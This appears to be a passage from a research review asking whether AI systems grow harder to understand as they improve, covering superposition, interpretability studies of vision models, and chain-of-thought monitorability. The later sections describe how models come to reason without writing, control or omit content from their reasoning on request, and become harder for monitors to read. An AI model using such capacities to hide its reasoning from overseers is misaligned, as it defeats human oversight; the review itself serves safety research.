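*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks do store features this way. The networks had to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on common features kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites, like the snout and the traffic light. At 90%, it stored all five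 as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. As the researchers varied a feature's rarity and importance, networks switched abruptly between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension.

Large networks have much more room to store extra features beyond their number of dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions aren't exactly at right angles, each stored feature causes slight interference, which makes other features look weakly present. Networks can filter out much of this interference with a step that sets negative values to zero. Versions of the toy network without that step never stored more features than they had dimensions.

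The curve depends on how a network uses extra neurons. It could give each feature its own neuron, which would make neurons easier to read as networks grow. Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, use a working definition of a feature as something that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. But a larger network could also store additional rare features, with just as many features sharing each neuron. Elhage and colleagues observe that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and caution that it is very unclear which of their toy results carry over to real networks.

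### Why wider language models predict better

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connect superposition to scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as models grow. They adapted the toy network to control the amount of superposition by changing how training pushed the weights towards or away from zero. With little superposition, the network stored the most common features and ignored the others, and its loss depended on how often the ignored features appeared. With strong superposition, it stored every feature, and its loss came mainly from interference.

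Geometry limits how small the interference can get. When a space of m dimensions holds far more than m directions, spread out as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width of a network halves the overlap. Accordingly, doubling the toy network's width halved its loss across a wide range of feature frequencies.

The researchers then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. These models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, a number known as the model's width. The overlaps between tokens shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, so doubling the width removed about 47% of it.

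The selection argument assumes that readable structure uses up capacity, which here can be counted in dimensions. A language model that reserved a dimension for each token could not represent most of its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. This method would raise performance but also make single neurons more ambiguous.

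In Liu and colleagues' results, the directions in a wider model overlap less if the number of features stays fixed, so each one gives a cleaner signal. This should help tools that search for directions, but it helps little when someone inspects single neurons, because every feature is still spread over many of them. The benefit in practice depends on how many features a larger model stores. Developers fix the size of the vocabulary, but the number of abstract concepts may grow with the model, and Liu and colleagues did not count those concepts or ask people to read them.

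### People reading neurons in image classifiers

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested human readers on nine image classifiers. The oldest was GoogLeNet, another name for Olah's InceptionV1. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%.

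The researchers picked 767 units, which are neurons or small groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of a picture. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new pictures they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing gives a score of 50%. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 people saw each unit.

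People chose correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model they were reading. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and no model was easier to read than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The gain in clarity that Olah saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1 therefore did not continue in single units, even though accuracy kept rising.

A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The researchers used the pictures that activated each unit most and least. When they chose slightly less extreme pictures for two of the models, scores fell steeply. People had apparently learned what a unit does at its peak, which is a small part of its behaviour. In another version, participants learned from synthetic pictures generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Scores were lower from the start, tended to be worse for more accurate models,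 and dropped almost to chance on the harder trials.

Human tests like this are too expensive to repeat on a large scale. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a 2024 paper by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with software that measures how closely each new picture resembles the strongly and weakly activating examples, then estimates the chance that a person would choose correctly. Its average scores for the original models correlated with the human scores at 0.98, and its scores for single units at 0.80. The researchers also used it to pick out unusually easy and hard units that nobody had tested, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted.

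The software scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Units tended to be less readable in models that classified pictures more accurately, and they also tended to become less readable as a model grew more accurate during training. The training result is the most direct evidence on whether readability erodes, because it comes from giving the same network the same test at successive stages.

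However, a flaw in the two-picture test makes scores hard to compare across models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what a unit detects. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the newer ViT-B/32, presumably by rejecting whichever picture looked more like the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 had beaten ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80% in the 2023 study, but subtracting these baseline scores puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

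The software also uses the weakly activating examples, so its scores may contain the same distortion. But to explain the trend across 835 models, the distortion would have to be smaller in more accurate models. The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 doesn't settle whether it is.

### Reading features instead of neurons

Tests on single neurons are a poor check of Olah's claim about crisp concepts, because a network could have clear concepts and still spread each one over many neurons. Colin and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a longer list of features with only a few active at a time. They applied this method to six networks. Two were trained on pictures with category labels, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data for use in many tasks.

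Participants studied pictures that activated a feature, with heat maps showing where. Some then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to appear. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people:

| Network | Training | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Similarity of descriptions |
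| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models were harder to read than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. The tool did not remove the difference, so superposition in single neurons can't be the whole explanation. People also judged their own understanding poorly. They felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores on both measures in the table.

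Colin and colleagues conclude that how well a network performs is unrelated to how readable its features are, but they studied only six networks, too few to support that conclusion. With a sample that small, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The correlations between readability and accuracy on ImageNet ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and those with accuracy at marking out the objects in a picture ranged from −0.54 to −0.77. Both sets suggest a trade-off, although a third task, grouping the parts of an object, showed almost no relationship. A larger study might find that better networks are harder to read, or that the pattern in these six was due to chance.

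The two comparisons within model families are more favourable to Olah. ViT-B is larger than ViT-S and was easier to read on both measures in the table, and DINOv3 was easier to read than its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages features that respond to a small region of the picture, and people found such features much easier to locate and describe. The correlation between this property and the clicking score was 0.91. The labels may have helped ViT-B in a similar way, since people chose the categories. If so, the difference in the table comes more from what the developers trained each network to do than from how well it does it.

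In language models, the clearest evidence comes from networks designed to be readable. Madsen and colleagues trained two families of these networks, along with ordinary counterparts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. All four measures of interpretability improved with more computing power. The trends also gave reasonable predictions for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose loss came within 0.11 of the forecast.

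This is good evidence that legibility that developers build into a model can survive scaling, but it does not show that an ordinary language model's features get cleaner as the model grows. A direct test would apply the same feature-finding tool to several sizes of one ordinary model, then ask people to predict when each feature will respond to new text. Researchers would also need to check the tool at each size, because a tool that missed more of a larger model's activity could make that model look cleaner than it is.

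### Patterns that people don't use

Olah expects networks' concepts to become alien once the networks pass human performance. Image classifiers are useful for checking this because some now match or beat people on ImageNet.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network can use patterns that are invisible to people. They made tiny changes to photographs so that an ordinary network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the altered photograph "cat". To a person, the resulting collection was full of wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on this collection classified normal photographs far better than chance, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that help identify cats in normal photographs. These patterns are a real instance of something like the thousand faint cues in the example from Tsipras and colleagues.

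Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, examined whether such differences grow as networks improve. Players of an online game had marked the parts of nearly 200,000 pictures that they thought mattered for recognising the object, and they tended to pick features such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. The researchers mapped how strongly each pixel affected the output of each of 84 networks, and compared these maps with the players' markings.

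DenseNet121 agreed with people most, but reached only 38% of the agreement people had with one another. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, with 85.8% accuracy, reached 22% of human agreement, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks did no better than a single average map, used for every picture, that mostly marked the centre.

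Pixel maps are a rough guide to what a network uses. Tsipras and colleagues found that they look like noise for ordinary networks, so some of the disagreement could come from the maps. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* by comparing networks with brains. They tested how well the internal activity of 135 networks could predict the activity of 95 neurons, recorded in two monkeys from a brain region that helps recognise objects. More accurate networks tended to predict the neurons less well. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but the researchers found the same trend in three other sets of recordings.

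*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks matched monkey neurons more closely as their accuracy improved, until they reached about 70% on ImageNet. By then, the best networks could account for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. After that, the match got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on a version of the benchmark, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

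Olah predicted a rise followed by a fall, but the fall started earlier than he expected. He put the turning point at around human performance, and networks with 70% accuracy were still well short of that. Some of what the later networks learned is also less strange than "alien concepts" suggests. Linsley, Feng and Serre's examples include background textures and watermarks. A person wouldn't use a watermark to recognise an object, but would easily understand a network that does.

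A network that resembles a brain is not necessarily easy to understand. A monkey's visual cortex is very hard to read, so a network that copied it perfectly could be too. These studies are therefore better evidence that accurate networks work differently from people than that people cannot understand those networks.

### Training that keeps networks closer to people

Networks can become more accurate without drifting away from human vision. Fel and colleagues developed the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the loss that penalises a network when its pixel map differs from the human one. In their main comparison, all four networks trained with it were more accurate and more similar to people than versions trained on accuracy alone.

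The method trains networks on the same kind of map that the researchers used to measure success, so the gain in similarity could have been superficial. The monkey recordings are a better check, because the networks were never trained on them. The six networks that Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues trained with the harmonizer predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the other networks they tested. Ordinary training evidently did not find solutions that were at least as accurate and closer to biological vision, much as Rudin argues that developers pass over readable models for tabular data.

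Training networks to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to a picture has given more mixed results. This training should discourage networks from using the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues isolated, because small changes can easily alter those patterns. Among the networks that Linsley, Feng and Serre compared with human maps, a ResNet-50 trained this way was the closest match. In the 2023 reading experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, the resistant ResNet-50 was much easier to read from synthetic pictures than the ordinary version, and only GoogLeNet was comparable. But people still learned more from natural pictures, and the resistant version's advantage largely disappeared when they used those. Resistance also made no difference to how well networks predicted the monkey neurons.

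### Do strong networks converge?

Some researchers expect strong networks to become more alike, because they are all learning about the same world. This idea is called the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is right, and people's concepts also fit the world well, better networks might end up with concepts that people share.

Some brain data support this. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compared four sizes of DINOv3 and found that the score for predicting brain responses rose steadily but only slightly with size, from 0.096 for the smallest to 0.107 for the largest. This conflicts with the decline in the monkey studies, but those studies pooled networks of many designs and ranked them by accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the DINOv3 comparison changed only the size of a single design. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), which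 compared 630 vision and language networks with brain scans, also argues for convergence.

Agreement between networks is a separate matter. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) gave pictures of galaxies to many networks and measured how often two networks placed the same galaxies close together. For most of the models it tested, those that performed better also agreed more with the others. DINOv3 was an exception. Its smaller versions learn by imitating a very large one. On one telescope's pictures, going from 21 million to 86 million parameters raised agreement with that teacher from 25.0% to 26.0% but lowered agreement with unrelated models from 24.3% to 23.1%. Two networks can therefore become more alike because one learned from the other, which is little evidence that either has found the natural way to describe a galaxy.

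Even if strong networks all converged on the same concepts, those concepts could be alien to people. Shared features would still save a great deal of work, because researchers could reuse what they learned from one network and concentrate on the parts of the next that are new. Olah imagines translating a network into code that people can read, and accepts that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that running their simple test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing the 70 million units in the automated study would cost about $250 million. A larger network can therefore be harder to read as a whole even if each of its features is clearer.

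Hubinger doubts that legibility has to fall at the end of Olah's curve. He thinks the drop comes from assuming that people interpret networks without help, and that legibility might keep rising or level off if AI systems helped them. People would then depend on an AI's explanation of concepts they could not have worked out alone, and would need a way to test whether that explanation was faithful.

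## Do stronger reasoning models write less readable reasoning?

People can partly follow a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, without interpreting its internals. But training usually rewards only the final answer, so little stops tuning from making the reasoning harder to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this kind of reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the paper's many authors.

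Tuning can make a model's reasoning harder to follow in three ways. The language can drift from ordinary usage, the model can write less, or it can do more of its reasoning inside the network. The clearest examples of strange language come from 2025 models. In the strongest 2026 models, changes in how much they write and how much they can solve without writing are better documented than changes in language.

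### Why the text starts out readable

A model learns human patterns of argument in pretraining, partly from worked solutions such as textbook proofs and forum answers. Reinforcement learning starts from these patterns, so at first it can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes.

A private code is also hard to develop gradually. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model has to read whatever it writes, and it learned to read from human language. A code word helps only if the model both writes it in the right place and uses it correctly when reading it back.

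Many developers also penalise a model for straying far from the one it started as. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D

Here D measures how far the tuned model's word choices have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at a certain point the starting model would write a code word 1% of the time, and the tuned model always writes it. Each use adds ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, to D. If β is 0.001, a hundred code words add 0.46 to the penalty, nearly half the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

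These restraints favour text that resembles the starting model's, whether or not it is readable. Developers who weaken the penalty so that reinforcement learning can change the model more also allow its language to drift further.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a clear case of drift. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, was rewarded only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, but they also became hard to read and often mixed languages.

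Neither reward favoured mixing languages, but reinforcement learning scores a whole attempt at once. If a model happens to use a Chinese word in a successful English solution, training makes that word more likely, along with the steps that made the solution succeed. Mixing may also have helped slightly if some ideas take fewer tokens in one language than in another.

For its next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and added a second term to the reward:

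reward = correctness + (words in the target language ÷ all words)

If correctness is worth 1 and the target language is English, a correct answer earns 1.75 when 150 of the 200 words in its chain of thought are English, and 2 when all of them are. DeepSeek reported that this language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance. In a later test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent throughout training, while without it the language became steadily less consistent. Math scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

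This test supports the claim that tuning erodes legibility, since legibility fell when nothing protected it. Preventing the fall reduced performance only slightly. However, the reward counts words without checking whether they make sense, so a page of English nonsense would get a full score, and a mix of languages that a bilingual engineer could easily follow would get a lower one.

### Do the unreadable parts help?

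*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) includes extracts from the chains of thought of o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" kept recurring in places where their ordinary meanings hardly fit. DeepSeek's reward would have missed this drift because the words are all English.

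A reader can't tell from the text alone whether a word like this is shorthand for something, filler or a leftover habit. Removing the word should make the model do worse only if the word helped it reach the answer.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models. All except the Claude models produced passages that neither people nor AI readers could follow, then gave clear final answers. The text was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But across repeated attempts at the same questions, he found no correlation between legibility and correctness.

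Both results could be true if the illegible passages contain real steps that the model could have written just as well in plain words. Removing the passages would then remove the steps, but an attempt that states them clearly would do just as well. Alternatively, performance may have fallen because the cuts left gaps, and a model rarely has to continue from reasoning full of gaps. Cutting the same amount of legible text from similar places would show how much of the fall came from the gaps.

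Jose's resampling result is more encouraging for developers. If clear and unclear attempts succeed equally often, training could favour the clear ones with little loss of performance, as DeepSeek's language reward did. The effect of difficulty is harder to interpret. Hard questions lead to longer chains of thought, which give the model more opportunity to drift, and a company hosting an open model can also cause garbled text, for instance by making the choice of each token too random.

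### Shorter chains of thought

Every token of reasoning takes computing power and makes the user wait, so some developers reward brevity:

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

Suppose the penalty per token, λ, is 0.00002 and a correct answer is worth 1. Cutting 1,000 tokens raises the reward by 0.02, as much as a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of being right. Training will therefore tend to remove any 1,000-token passage that increases this chance by less than two points. A reminder of what a symbol stands for, or a reason for trying one method before another, may barely help the model even when it helps an outside reader a great deal.

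*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments that included a model whose compressed chains of thought had become less monitorable. Conversely, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and the accompanying paper reported in December 2025 that longer chains of thought were typically more monitorable, based on experiments that varied how long models reasoned.

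*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a reader by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of harmless cases it passes. A reader that flags 90% of the bad cases and passes 95% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero, because it passes no harmless cases. The reader in these tests was GPT-5 Thinking, a model that can read a very long text quickly. A person with ten minutes might learn more from 500 clear words than from 20,000, so the result does not show that longer reasoning is more legible to people.

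OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says it did not intend this. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post about OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attributes much of the model's lower monitorability under ordinary conditions to its shorter reasoning, which gives a reader less evidence. The shorter reasoning could mean that Astra has stopped repeating itself, in which case readers lose little, or that steps earlier models had to write out now happen inside the network.

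### Problems solved without writing

The design of an ordinary language model limits how much reasoning it can do without writing. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on results from the layers below it. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 dependent steps before it writes anything. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so writing 5,000 tokens allows up to 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 steps in sequence. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stated that standard architectures can't do long sequences of reasoning without the chain of thought, and predicted that this would remain true in the near future.

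A better network can solve harder problems in the same number of steps by doing more in each one. Pretraining directly encourages this. Suppose a textbook prints "17 × 24 = 408" without working. A model that can only narrow the answer to a hundred equally likely numbers gives 408 a probability of 1%, for a loss of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. A model that works out the product internally has a loss close to zero. Some of the improvement in perplexity during pretraining can therefore come from learning to reason without writing it out.

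The measurements fit this account. OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle linked lower perplexity to more unwritten reasoning, and found that some changes in architecture also increase unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that the correlation is strong and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. The correlation calls for some caution because models with lower perplexity are often also larger and newer, and may have memorized more of the problems and answers in their training data.

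AISI, the British institute that tests models before their release, reported in December that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). It measures unwritten reasoning by giving models maths problems and allowing no written working, and it rates each problem by how long a person would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached only about 6 minutes. These times are estimates for people, and a model may answer in seconds.

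Contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If test problems or close copies of them get into the training data, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. This is a particular concern here because recall requires no written steps. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that AISI gave this warning in September, when it had had little time for testing and its estimate for Astra was about 30 minutes. 凤凰网科技's account of the December figures mentions no check that ruled contamination out.

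Testing Astra on new problems, written after OpenAI collected the training data, would largely settle whether contamination inflated the estimate. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. Contamination would have to have inflated the estimate more than sixfold to erase Astra's lead over earlier models.

The test also measures what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write. In normal use, Astra may still write out the steps of a problem it could solve without them. Forty minutes of mathematics is also much less than the day or more of skilled work that agents now often complete in one task. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

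### Looped networks and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can make a network perform more unwritten steps by sending each token through the same layers more than once. Engineers call this a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 blocks of layers. Each token goes through all 22 blocks, and the result then goes through them again with the same weights, for a total of 44 steps.

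The second pass takes about as much computing as 22 extra blocks would, but it adds no weights to store. Nanbeige's developers found that further passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B loops more, sending each token through 48 blocks four times, for 192 steps. In a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer, the number of passes can vary by token. The network produces a halting probability after every pass and stops when the total exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.99 and the first three values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after the third pass. A network like this can do more work on the hard parts of a problem without writing it out.

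Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, and that the technique would make less of such models' thinking visible. The report alarmed safety researchers, partly because Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper had cited research on the same technique. OpenAI disputed the report, according to Mills. Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

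His reply leaves open whether Astra uses looping because, as Raschka points out, it would also fit a network with twice as many ordinary blocks. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses some form of looping, although OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it. He credits most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data.

For legibility, the total depth matters more than whether the layers repeat. A network of 50 layers that runs twice allows 100 unwritten steps in sequence, the same as an ordinary network of 100 layers. If GPT-4 allowed 100 steps and Astra allows 200, the increase is only as many steps as GPT-4 would gain by writing one more token. But counting steps may understate the change, because a written token passes on less information than a loop does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, whereas a loop passes on the network's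 whole internal state, which is thousands of numbers.

Critics worry more about later models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who fears that developers will add loops until models reason almost entirely inside the network. Nanbeige's experience suggests that extra loops aren't always worthwhile, but a company that made them worthwhile would have a commercial reason to use them. The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that developers might turn down a change that slightly improves a model if it makes the chain of thought much less legible. A company that did so would give up the improvement, while a competitor could still adopt it.

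### A reversal in OpenAI's findings

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported evidence that further tuning might even protect the chain of thought. The study measured how well models could control the form and content of their reasoning. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or ending every sentence with a certain word. They then counted how often the models complied.

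Readers can rely more on a model's written reasoning when the model has little control over what it writes. If a model has to write certain steps to reach the answer, and can't easily write anything else, the text is likely to contain those steps. Readers have less reason to rely on the text if the model can shape it freely and still solve the problem.

The 13 models in the study complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning reduced control, and so did reinforcement learning, which cut the score of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, more than tenfold during training. OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

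Models' control over their chains of thought rose within months. The OpenAI system card compares chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, because control is harder to maintain over a longer text. In that range, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's overall advantage may be even larger, since it can often solve a problem in fewer tokens.

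The odds of complying were about 1 to 58 for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 1 to 5 for Sol and 1.6 to 1 for Astra. Measured this way, the rise was already under way with Sol and continued at a similar pace with Astra, with the odds growing about elevenfold and then eightfold. Astra made the largest jump in percentage points, but percentage points are a poor measure of a trend that starts near zero.

The effect of reinforcement learning had also reversed. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the March study, said that Astra's control had increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. The OLMo result may have been a poor guide to frontier training. That model had 7 billion parameters and its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, so nothing in that training would have maintained its ability to follow instructions about style. Companies train frontier models on a much wider range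 of tasks, many of which involve detailed instructions.

AISI's December tests showed the same trend. When researchers asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI limits this finding to models given explicit instructions and gives no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use. The results therefore show that models are getting better at this when asked, but the text they produce in response to users' requests may have changed much less.

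### Rival explanations

Korbak attributes Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He also reports that control correlates strongly with unwritten reasoning across several generations of models. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, which would support a general cause of this kind.

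*Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the drop is too large for Astra's general abilities to explain. Based on those abilities, the paper would have predicted unwritten reasoning worth 5 to 9 minutes of human work, but AISI's September estimate was 30 minutes. The prediction extends a trend in OpenAI's own models by eye, and contamination could account for part of the difference. Astra's perplexity may also have improved more than its general abilities did. If OpenAI's figures for successive models showed that Astra fit the usual relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, that would explain most of the difference.

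Architecture remains a plausible contributor, since OpenAI's lifecycle study found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. The dispute is over how much they improved it in Astra. OpenAI could test this by training two networks, one looped, to the same perplexity and giving both the same problems without written steps. A difference between their results would be a drawback of the looped design that better prediction in general could not explain.

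Reinforcement learning explains the rise in control better than the rise in unwritten reasoning. Korbak's comparison follows one model through training, so differences in size, age or pretraining can't account for the result, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Pachocki suggests that the boundary between supervised and unsupervised text has blurred because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. A model that learns to adjust its messages to a reader might start adjusting its reasoning in the same way.

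Developers can also put training pressure on the chain of thought by accident. Claude models had much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did before Astra, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that this may be because Anthropic had unintentionally trained on Claude's chains of thought. If so, such training could give a high degree of control even to a model less capable than Astra.

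The last possible cause is training data written by other models, which OpenAI's lifecycle study found can increase control. This may be because such data contains many chains of thought, so a model learns to treat reasoning as another kind of text it can write in different styles. Recent web pages also contain much discussion of how companies read their models' reasoning, and a model may learn from that too. Developers can change this cause more easily than general capability, because they can filter such text out of the training data and see whether control falls.

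## Can people follow systems that outperform them?

According to the gap claim, people can't follow systems that outperform them, even with clear teaching. To test this, researchers need a field where AI is stronger than people and where they can score what people have learned. Chess and Go meet both conditions, because the best programs beat every human player and can grade a player's moves. Mathematics is harder to use, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether anyone has understood it.

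### How often chess engines choose human moves

Chess programs had clearly overtaken the best human players by 2005. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often such programs choose the move a person chose in the same position. They used games from Lichess, a free chess site, and sorted them by the players' ratings into nine levels from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 test positions per level.

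Stockfish is a chess engine that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the results with rules written by experts. It chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its strongest version matched up to 46% of human moves, and its weakest matched 26%. Leela's play became more like people's as it got stronger, probably because people often find the good move and a stronger engine finds it more often.

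The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but trains on human games. They trained nine versions, one for each skill level, on 12 million games each. At their best, the versions they list matched 50.8% to 52.9% of human players' moves, usually for players close to the level they had trained on.

Maia does better because its objective rewards it for predicting mistakes. Suppose a capture wins a pawn but loses the game several moves later, and 60% of players at some level make it. An engine tuned to win avoids the capture, so it fails to match those players. Maia's training loss is lowest when it gives the capture a probability of 60%, so it predicts the capture and is right 60% of the time. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search found dangers that the players had missed.

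No program could match every move, because players at the same level choose different moves in the same position. But Maia had not reached that limit. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia.

These figures measure how differently engines and people play, so they are weak evidence about what people can follow. A club player who falls for the capture may understand the mistake as soon as someone shows her the next few moves.

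AlphaZero also uses many ideas that chess players already have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal activity of the network, which was not trained on human games. The overlap may be smaller in a network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. This fits Olah's prediction of alien concepts, but another possible explanation is that the deeper layers used the familiar concepts to pick a move and then stopped storing them.

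### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested the gap claim more directly by trying to teach people ideas that AlphaZero has and chess players lack. Nobody had names for these ideas, so the researchers searched for them inside the network:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The difference should reflect something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
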